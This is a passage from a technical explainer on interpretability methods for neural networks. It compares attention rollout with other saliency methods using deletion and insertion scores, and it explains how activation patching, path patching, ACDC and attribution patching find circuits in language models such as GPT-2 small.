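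Suppose an image has four patches and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. If removing the patches one by one lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the deletion score is the average of those four values, 0.175. An order that removes the dog's head third might give 0.85, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, for a score of 0.51. The deletion score depends only on the order, so a map that gives the head 0.99 does no better than one that gives it 0.26 if both rank the patches in the same order.

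Hiding a few pixels can confuse a model without removing anything it relied on, so a low deletion score doesn't guarantee that a map shows the model's evidence. Schinagl and colleagues trained a network to produce maps that optimise the two scores directly. On one image classifier, its deletion score was 0.138, compared with 0.286 for Grad-CAM, a widely used method that weights a layer's activations by the gradient of the chosen class. They had to rank larger regions during training, because ranking single pixels could have taught the network to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. The scores also depend on what replaces the removed pixels, so they average over black, grey and blurred replacements.

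### The experiment of 2020

Abnar and Zuidema ran the correlation test on their six-layer encoder, which predicts whether a verb is singular or plural. They compared the scores at the summary token with both references for 2,000 test sentences. The table gives the average correlation for scores computed up to each layer.

| Layer | Blank-out: raw attention | Rollout | Flow | Gradients: raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
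|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 | −0.06 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

At the last layer, rollout and attention flow agree with blank-out far better than raw attention does. But first-layer raw attention agrees almost as well (0.69), without multiplying attention matrices together. When gradients are the reference, rollout scores 0.54 and first-layer raw attention scores 0.53, and only flow is clearly ahead.

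In the first row, the correlation falls from 0.69 to 0.32, even though first-layer rollout is just $0.5\,W_1+0.5\,I$. In the summary token's row of $W_1$, this halves every weight and then adds 0.5 to the summary token's own score, so all the words keep their order. The fall must therefore come from the summary token alone moving to the top of the ranking. One token can have this much effect. If two rankings of ten tokens agree perfectly, moving the last token of one to first place lowers their correlation from 1 to 0.45.

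The identity term's fixed contribution to the summary token's score halves with each layer, falling to 1/64 after six layers. Some of rollout's rise from 0.32 to 0.71 may therefore come from this decrease rather than from a better estimate of which words matter.

Uniform attention in the upper layers supports the same conclusion. Multiplying by a nearly uniform matrix averages the rows of the matrix below it, so the product mainly reflects what the lower layers attended to. If this happened here, rollout recovered information that was already visible in the first layer but missing from the last layer's attention map. This helps someone who would otherwise look only at the last layer, but it is weak evidence that tracing paths through the network adds anything.

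Agreement also varied a lot between sentences. For last-layer rollout and blank-out, the average was 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so agreement was much poorer for some sentences.

The advantage nearly disappeared in a second model. Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients on 100 samples for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. With standard deviations of about 0.2 and only 100 samples, differences this small may be noise. They did not report blank-out scores for this model, so these results should be compared only with the gradient columns of the table. Verb number is an unusually easy case because one noun determines the answer, while the sentiment of a review can depend on many words with opposite effects.

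"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" also tests two sentences, each with a hidden pronoun, to check whether the scores for the two people mentioned match which pronoun, "his" or "her", BERT rated as more likely. Rollout and flow both matched in the first sentence, but only flow matched in the second. Two sentences are too few to choose between the methods.

### One object or two

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, ran deletion tests on a standard image classifier that divides each picture into 196 patches. They blacked out the patches one by one and, like Achtibat and colleagues, took the difference between the areas for lowest-first and highest-first removal. A good method should make this difference large. They compared rollout with the LRP-based method Chefer and colleagues proposed in 2020, using ImageNet and images from VOC and COCO that contain two classes of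 object.

| Images | Highest first: rollout | Highest first: LRP | Difference: rollout | Difference: LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| VOC, two classes | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

Rollout is moderately worse on ImageNet and much worse on the other two sets, probably because it is class-agnostic. If a picture shows an elephant and a zebra, rollout produces one map for both. When the test is for "elephant" but many of the top patches show the zebra, removing those patches leaves the evidence for "elephant" in place and may even make "elephant" more probable. ImageNet labels name a single object, so there are fewer chances for the map to highlight the wrong one. Deiseroth and colleagues had already attributed rollout's tendency to highlight irrelevant tokens to its being class-agnostic.

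The image collections differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that explanation. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) comes closer to testing it, using a transformer that classifies breast magnetic resonance images (MRI) as no lesion, benign or malignant. The study took several methods that use gradients to explain a chosen class and made them class-agnostic by averaging each method's maps over all three classes.

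Gradient Attention Rollout, a version of rollout that weights attention by gradients, had a deletion score of 0.336 (lower is better) when it explained a specific class. After averaging, its score was 0.409, almost the same as plain rollout's 0.413. A random order scored 0.512. Most of the benefit of adding gradients seems to have come from targeting a specific class. The control isn't perfect, because Poolpol and colleagues also replaced the gradients with their absolute values, which discards the difference between evidence for and against a class. The same treatment worsened Grad-CAM's score more, from 0.336 to 0.475, well behind plain rollout.

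Attention from the last layer alone scored 0.407 in the same test, so multiplying attention matrices across layers gave no benefit on these scans. The test set had only 116 samples, and the model classified 57% of them correctly. Faithfulness can still be tested on an inaccurate model, but the results may not carry over to a more accurate one.

Su and Luo also measured how well the maps overlap with the outlines of objects, and on ImageNet this reverses the order of the two methods. Rollout had an overlap of 0.36 and the LRP-based method 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. The LRP-based maps had 91% of their marked area inside the object but covered only 22% of the object. If a classifier recognises an elephant by its trunk, a map that marks only the trunk is faithful but has a low overlap. Rollout can therefore have a better overlap and still have a worse deletion score.

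### Models that answer questions about images

In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a comparison more favourable to rollout. They tested models that take an image and a question, write out some reasoning and give an answer. They kept each response fixed and changed the input in up to 20 steps, by blurring parts of the image or replacing words of the question with padding. At each step, they measured how likely the model was to produce the same response, and rescaled the result so that the intact input scores 1 and the fully altered input scores 0.

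Besides AttnLRP, the comparison included Information Flow Routes, which traces contributions through a graph of token states and model components, and VTRACE, the paper's own method. The table averages the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, over six sets of questions.

| Method | Image only: insertion | Image only: deletion | Image and text: insertion | Image and text: deletion |
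|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| VTRACE | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

When image patches are ranked only against each other, rollout does as well as two much more elaborate methods on insertion but worse on deletion. This can happen when the image contains the same evidence more than once. The top-ranked patches may include enough evidence to restore the answer, but if they leave out the rest, the model can still answer after they are removed.

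Yuan and colleagues also used a stricter measure that penalises a method when the sizes of its scores don't match the sizes of the effects. Rollout averaged 0.45 on insertion of image patches, ahead of Information Flow Routes (0.43) and AttnLRP (0.41).

Rollout had both its best and its worst results on a second model, InternVL3.5-8B. With image patches alone, it beat AttnLRP and Information Flow Routes on insertion in all three sets of questions. On a set of visual puzzles, it even slightly beat VTRACE (0.622 against 0.617). But when Yuan and colleagues ranked image patches and words together on MMStar, a set of questions that require looking at the image, rollout's insertion score was 0.54, against 0.69 for AttnLRP and 0.72 for Information Flow Routes, and its deletion score was about twice theirs.

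Rollout's bias toward early tokens may contribute to this. The prompt puts the image before the question, so the causal mask raises the scores of patches relative to words, and a test that ranks patches only against each other can't detect that. But the bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-VL-8B received its prompts in the same order and showed a much smaller gap.

VTRACE also adds up paths, so its lead is not evidence against doing so. For each pair of tokens, it measures how well the vector that one token contributes lines up with the total update at the other. It then sums the products of these numbers over all paths through the sequence, including paths through the words of the model's own reasoning. When Yuan and colleagues left out the indirect paths, insertion for image and text together fell from 0.61 to 0.47. This suggests that summing over paths can help when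 the numbers along them describe what the tokens contribute. The experiment doesn't test rollout's own product, however, because VTRACE's paths run from token to token instead of from layer to layer.

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, compared rollout with raw attention on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using 1,000 captioned photographs. They removed the pixels each method ranked highest and measured the log-likelihood of the model's output, scaled so that the original image scores 100 and a blank one 0. A lower score therefore indicates a better ranking. After they removed the top 30% of pixels, the score was 73.5 for raw attention, 58.5 for rollout and 52.9 for AttnLRP. After they removed only 5%, rollout (84.8) was no better than raw attention (84.4), and on a second collection of images it was slightly worse. Combining the layers clearly improved the broader ranking but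 not the top of it. Attention sinks among the image patches would have this effect, since they attract high scores and removing them deprives the model of little visual information, but Gong and colleagues did not test for them.

### A good result on semiconductor wafers

Rollout's best deletion result comes from factory inspection. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained four classifiers on small images of semiconductor wafers whose faulty chips form patterns such as a ring or a scratch. They explained a vision transformer with rollout and the other three models with Grad-CAM, and deleted pixels by setting them to zero. The vision transformer with rollout scored 0.211, compared with 0.432 for Swin, a transformer that processes images in local windows, and 0.495 and 0.525 for two convolutional networks.

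This comparison changes both the model and the explanation method. A deletion score depends on how quickly a particular model loses confidence, so a fragile model would get a low score with almost any map. Jia and colleagues checked this by removing pixels in random order. The transformer scored 0.480 and the other models scored between 0.475 and 0.508, so it was not unusually fragile. However, Grad-CAM did no better than chance on the two convolutional networks, so beating those maps is only weak evidence that rollout matches what the model relies on.

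The tests of several methods on the same transformer are more informative. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, last-layer attention 0.367 and rollout 0.211, where lower is better. Multiplying the attention matrices across layers made a large difference in these tests, unlike on the breast scans. This is probably the clearest evidence that doing so can improve an explanation.

Rollout still missed much of what the model relies on. RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image and averages the masks, weighted by the model's confidence, scored 0.093 on the same transformer. RISE needed 4,000 forward passes per image, compared with one for rollout.

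The result also depended on setting the removed pixels to zero. When Jia and colleagues blurred them instead, the deletion score for rollout rose to 0.693, and one of the convolutional networks with Grad-CAM became the best pair at 0.559. They argue that zero is the natural choice for wafers because it is the value of the empty background, while blurring may leave a compact cluster of faults recognisable. This is a reasonable defence of the original test, but the ranking of the four pairs still depends on how the removed pixels are filled, which is unrelated to the explanations.

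On a second task, telling good products from defective ones in colour photographs, rollout came last. Its deletion score was 0.770 (lower is better), compared with 0.413 to 0.671 for the models with Grad-CAM. Last-layer attention did even worse on the same transformer (0.857), so multiplying attention across layers again helped. Yet rollout's map overlapped best with the actual defects, at 0.244 against 0.141 for the best of the others, so an inspector would probably have preferred it even though it was less faithful than the Grad-CAM maps. The transformer was also the least accurate of the four models, and this part of the study used only one training run, so it is hard to say why the order reversed.

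### What replaces the missing pixels

In the breast MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues examined the choice of replacement more systematically by repeating the deletion test with black patches, white patches and patches set to the darkest value in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which leaves the pixels unchanged but stops the transformer from attending to the removed patches. The table gives the deletion scores for a random order and three class-specific methods. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies activations and gradients entry by entry.

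| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout ranks first with black patches, Grad-CAM ranks first with white patches or the darkest value, and the two tie under attention masking. Their confidence intervals overlap in every case, so the changes in which method ranks first may be due to chance.

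A more serious problem, shown in the random column, is that a random order does as well as any of the methods when the patches are black. The black and white values were far outside the range of the scans, and patches so unlike the training data can disrupt the model's output wherever they are. The test then measures this disruption instead of the importance of what the patches cover. Attention masking separates the methods from chance much better. Poolpol and colleagues used it for their other comparisons because they considered it the most principled way to remove a patch.

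Plain rollout was not run with all four replacements, but the wafer results show that its scores are just as sensitive to the choice of replacement. A deletion score for rollout therefore means little without the score for deleting in random order on the same model with the same replacement.

### When rollout is a useful baseline

Rollout is a reasonable baseline for an image classifier when the picture has one main object. It usually beats a random order and takes a single forward pass, so researchers who propose a method that needs more compute should show that it does better. They should also report attention from a single layer, because it matched rollout on the breast scans and in the first layer of the 2020 model. Without that comparison, they can't tell whether multiplying attention across layers helped.

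Rollout is a poor baseline for explaining why a model chose one class over another, or which of several objects it relied on. A class-specific method can outperform it merely because that method takes into account which class is being explained, while rollout does not. Gradient-weighted rollout would be a fairer baseline. In models that generate text, rollout is also biased towards early tokens and attention sinks. Achtibat and colleagues found that it did worse than random scores on a Llama model, so outperforming it there is almost no evidence that a method is good.

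## How do patching methods find the circuit behind a behaviour?

A deletion test changes part of the input and measures how the output responds. Patching methods instead change what a head or MLP inside the model outputs, or what it passes to one later component, and measure how much the prediction changes. The most studied example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", the name that appears only once.

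Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads. They measured the behaviour by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 similar sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, so the correct name was typically about 35 times as probable as the other.

### Swapping activations between two prompts

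Activation patching compares a clean prompt, such as the sentence above, with a corrupted prompt that removes the reason for the answer. If we change the second "John" to "Sally", the grammar stays the same but no name is repeated. The model then gives "Mary" and "John" roughly equal probability (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. In a third run, on the clean prompt, they overwrite one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, 0 on the corrupted prompt, and 2.1 on the clean prompt with one head's activation overwritten. Overwriting that head's activation has removed 1.4 of the 3.5, or 40%.

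The swap removes only the information that differs between the two prompts, here the information about the repeated name, whereas zero ablation would remove the head's entire output. A component that indicates a name should come next does so on both prompts, so swapping its output has no effect. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore partly determines which components the experiment can identify.

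Researchers also swap in the other direction, restoring clean activations during a run on the corrupted prompt, and the two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one fully recovers the answer. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one destroys the answer and restoring only one doesn't recover it.

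### Following single paths

When we replace a head's output, every later component that reads it is affected. The measured effect therefore doesn't show whether the head writes the answer itself or influences another head that does. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these cases. It changes what a head $h$ sends to a chosen set of receivers and leaves its other routes alone:

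1. Run the model on the clean prompt with $h$ set to its corrupted output and all other heads held at their clean outputs. Record what the receivers would now get as input.
2. Run the clean prompt again, give the receivers those inputs, and let everything after them compute normally.

If the receivers are the logits, this measures the head's direct effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues started with the logits and worked backwards, using corrupted prompts that replaced the original names with three unrelated ones.

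Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) had the largest positive effects on the logit difference. From the final position, they gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP and applied the head's OV transformation and the unembedding matrix. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called the three heads name movers. Two other heads lowered the logit of the name they attended to.

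Wang and colleagues then used path patching to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". They patched the paths into the name movers' queries and identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they corrupted what these heads sent to the queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These inhibition heads affect the prediction by changing where other heads attend, and rollout has no path for that influence.

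The inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", so something must already have marked that position. Another round of path patching identified the heads that do this. The table describes the circuit from the input upwards.

| Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is repeated, and where |
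| Induction | second "John" | "went" | give the same signal by another route |
| Inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |

The signal that reaches the inhibition heads mainly encodes the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs that carried the wrong position. This caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that they got by patching the inhibition heads directly. Outputs with the right position but a different name caused less than 8% of that drop.

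If the circuit makes the model avoid whichever name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model then predicted "John" over "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLPs out of their analysis, although the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP after the first.

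### Pruning the graph automatically

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three steps. The researcher chooses a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, decides what counts as a component, and then removes unnecessary parts by patching. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step.

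ACDC treats the model as a graph. In GPT-2 small, the nodes are the input embeddings, 144 heads, 12 MLPs and the logits. (Nodes could also be, for example, single neurons or the features that attribution graphs use.) Every component reads the sum of all earlier outputs from the residual stream, so it has an incoming edge from each earlier component. If we count a head's query, key and value inputs separately, there are 32,491 edges.

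The algorithm starts with all edges in place and visits the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node, it tries the incoming edges one at a time:

1. Replace what the edge carries with its corrupted value and run the model.
2. Compare the prediction with the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ.
3. If removing the edge increased the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave it out for good. Otherwise restore it.

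For example, with $\tau=0.02$, the method removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence from 0.10 to 0.11, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.15. Each decision depends on which edges have already been removed, so the order of testing can affect the result, as it did in one of their experiments.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a year later than 1517. Of roughly 32,000 edges, ACDC kept 68, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The method needs at least one run of the model per edge, and the whole search must be repeated for each behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) instead trained a single pruning policy on twelve behaviours and applied it to seven new ones without further training. The policy found mostly faithful circuits, but they were larger and took more computation to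 find than those from a separate search for each behaviour.

### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed, replaces the separate runs with a linear estimate. Let an edge run from component $u$ to component $v$, and let $z_u$ and $z'_u$ be the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts. The estimated change in the metric $M$ from corrupting the edge is

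$$\Delta M\approx(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\nabla_vM,$$

where $\nabla_vM$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt.

Suppose $u$ outputs $(1,2)$ on the clean prompt and $(0,1.5)$ on the corrupted one, and the gradient of the logit difference is $(0.8,0.4)$. The estimate is $(-1)(0.8)+(-0.5)(0.4)=-1.0$, so we expect the logit difference to fall by 1. Two forward passes give the outputs for all edges, and one backward pass gives the gradients. EAP then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

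EAP's estimates can be poor. On a small model that completes documentation in Python code, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the effects of real patching and tended to overstate those effects about twofold. The method still ranked the edges of known circuits well, and choosing a circuit depends on that ranking. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

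One cause of error is saturation. Suppose an edge carries a signal of 10 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference equals the signal up to a ceiling of 5. Corrupting the edge lowers the logit difference from 5 to 0. But EAP gives the edge a score of 0, because small changes to a signal of 10 don't affect the logit difference and the gradient there is zero.

EAP-IG, the version that Hanna and colleagues developed, averages gradients along a path between the two prompts. If $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score is

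$$(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_vM\Bigl(x'+\tfrac km(x-x')\Bigr).$$

They use $m=5$ steps. If the signal in the example grows steadily along the path, its values are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so it averages 0.4. The score is $-10\times0.4=-4$, much closer to the true effect of −5.

Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the metric, because the gradient is not zero at the blended prompts. On the clean prompt, the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, the smallest possible value, so the gradient is zero for every edge and EAP scores them all as zero.

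The change made a large difference on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. The edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP was essential, and EAP was the only method that didn't give it a high score. But averaging doesn't remove all error. On indirect object identification with the logit difference as metric, circuits from both EAP and EAP-IG recovered only about 60% of the behaviour, while circuits from real patching soon passed 80%.

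### How much of the behaviour a circuit recovers

These percentages measure circuit faithfulness. To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt but replace what every edge outside the circuit carries with its corrupted value. Let $m$ be the metric in this run, and $b$ and $b'$ the full model's values on the clean and corrupted prompts. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m-b'}{b-b'}.$$

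If the full model's logit difference in favour of the right answer is 3.5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, a circuit with a logit difference of 2.8 scores 0.8. The score exceeds 1 if the circuit's logit difference is larger than the full model's on the clean prompt, and it is negative if the circuit's logit difference is below that of the corrupted run.

The same faithfulness score can mean different things for different prompts. In subject-verb agreement, changing "keys" to "key" changes the right answer from "are" to "is". If the metric is 0.8 on the clean prompt and −0.8 on the corrupted one, a circuit that makes the two verbs equally likely has $m=0$ and a faithfulness of 0.5. In indirect object identification, the corrupted prompt has no right answer, so a circuit that makes the candidate names equally likely has a faithfulness of about 0.

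In a slightly different test, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads outside the circuit with their averages over three-name prompts. The logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original 3.56. They left all MLPs working normally, so this figure describes only the heads.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested this circuit with other reasonable procedures. When they ablated the edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads, and also followed the circuit's token positions, the median score rose well above 100%. This version best matched the circuit as Wang and colleagues had described it. Using activations from single corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position.

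A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 98%, but the average of the two ratios is 538%, because the second prompt's small denominator makes its ratio 1,000%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of the averages, which gives much lower scores on their data too.

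Miller and colleagues answer part of their own objection by arguing that the choice of ablation helps define the task. They show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the characters' positions. These are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so swapping activations doesn't change what the edge carries, and the circuit works without it. The circuit needs the edge if the activation is set to zero instead, because that destroys the positions.

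Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the correct circuit but searched with swapped activations, so ACDC appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly. The same reasoning applies to indirect objects. Mean ablation suits a researcher who only wants to know how the model chooses between names. If the circuit should also include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name at all, zero ablation is more suitable.

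This explains well why different ablations give different circuits, but not why scores vary between prompts under a single ablation. In that case, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. The 87% is an average over prompts that the circuit explains well and others that it doesn't, so researchers should report the spread as well as the average. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) responds to the dependence on ablation with software that runs six different checks on each circuit.

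### One behaviour, several circuits

Circuits also change with the prompts used to find them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple copying task in which the model sees a sequence like A B C D … A B C and has to predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, and added a control set that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per set on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

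The circuits had different edges, even across repeated runs on the same band. Yet circuits from one band generally worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs. When several edges can serve the same function, small differences between prompts may determine which one ACDC removes first.

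Their tests may have been too weak to detect a real difference in mechanism. To check, they trained small transformers on a task where one cue called for copying from the prompt and another for recalling a memorised answer. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying and recall used different groups of components, and the tests detected the difference in all six.

Their study also found that a lenient test can hide such variation. Some researchers test a circuit by keeping all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes any of them. Doing so raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

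The opposite problem occurs when a single circuit covers several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B for addition and for tracking objects. In the object task, the prompt lists what each of several boxes holds and the model has to name the contents of one of them. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on objects. The object circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found using an equal mixture of both kinds of prompt scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on objects. However, 15% of its edges came only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the object circuit, so it had mostly joined two mechanisms, which could not be seen from its high faithfulness.

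Even within a single task, a circuit found on one set of prompts may not work on another. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by using three people instead of two or a passive instead of an active sentence, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In only 43 pairs did each variant's circuit work on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs, only one of the circuits did, and in 7, neither did. For object tracking in Qwen2.5-7B, the score of the circuit for questions about the first object fell from 0.93 to 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

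The two studies are compatible, because all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs on sequence copying, the kind of task Bayat Makou and colleagues used, transferred in both directions. The mechanism seems to stay the same when the copied tokens change, but it sometimes changes with the sentence structure or the position of the answer. In both studies, running one circuit on the other's prompts was more informative than comparing their edges. Hanna and colleagues had already reached the same view. Their circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming an object's category had a node overlap of 0.58, but the category circuit scored 0.61 on the capital task and the capital circuit only 0.2 on the category task.

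Each study also proposes a remedy. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeat the search and keep the edges that most runs select. Rai and colleagues group the prompts by their edge scores, then look for one circuit per group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which is sensible because errors in the EAP-IG edge scores could affect the grouping.

### When the linear estimate fails

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, investigate where the errors of gradient-based estimates come from. Let $a$ be a component's activation, $\delta$ the change that patching makes to it, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. The next term in the Taylor series corrects for curvature:

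$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)\approx\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta.$$

If $M=a^2$ and patching changes $a$ from 3 to 1, the gradient is 6 and the linear estimate of the change in $M$ is $6\times(-2)=-12$. The second-order term is $\tfrac12\times2\times(-2)^2=4$, which brings the estimate to −8, the true change. In a real model the result is only approximate, because $M$ also has higher-order terms. Computing the second-order term takes one extra backward pass for each component.

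Most of the curvature comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change. In the models Zhang and Wang tested, it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the patched component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the activation function's curvature, as some earlier methods do, can therefore make the estimate worse.

A single correction can overshoot when the change is large, so Zhang and Wang then divide the change into several smaller steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

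| Model and task | Linear estimate | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

A single correction doubled the error on Pythia-410M, and even five steps helped little on factual questions. A single correction would also fail in the saturation example, where the gradient and the curvature are both zero at a signal of 10. Several steps help there because the later ones reach signals below the ceiling.

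Zhang and Wang decide which estimates to correct by dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first. In the $a^2$ example this ratio is 4/12, or 0.33. They suggest checking components with a ratio above 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although nearly two thirds of the components it flagged were not that far off. In GPT-2, one head in layer 4 ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the linear estimate. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. An error like this could leave an important head out of a circuit, so it makes sense to use the estimates to narrow the search and then patch the remaining candidates directly.

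### Components that compensate

Real patching can mislead too, because the rest of the model may respond to the change. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, they expected the logit difference to collapse, but it fell by only 5% because other heads, which they called backup name movers, copied "Mary" instead. They suspect, but did not test, that this comes from dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training and so trains the model not to depend on any one of them.

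If a head normally contributes 2 to the logit difference and backup heads add 1.5 when it is ablated, ablation lowers the logit difference by only 0.5. Path patching from the head directly to the logits measures the full 2, because it holds the other heads at their clean outputs. The 2 is how much the head contributes in a normal run, and the 0.5 is how much the model would lose without it.

A faithful circuit can leave out the backups. A simpler version of the indirect object circuit, without backups or the heads that lower the logit of "Mary", came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. Wang and colleagues therefore also test completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking that both still behave alike. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a search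 for the worst case found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the original logit difference. So the model has ways of doing the task that even the 26-head circuit does not include.

### Adding token positions

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found specifies the token positions at which each head acts. An inhibition head, for example, reads from the second "John" and writes at the final "to". Most automated methods list only components and edges, which they treat as equally relevant at every position.

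Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that adding up an edge's scores over positions can also select the wrong edges. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another has a total of 0, so it looks unimportant. An edge that scores 2 at a single position ranks below one that scores 1.5 at each of two positions, even though its largest effect is greater. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they ranked the edges with and without cancellation between positions, and 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed. When they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data, the rankings differed by only 3.9%.

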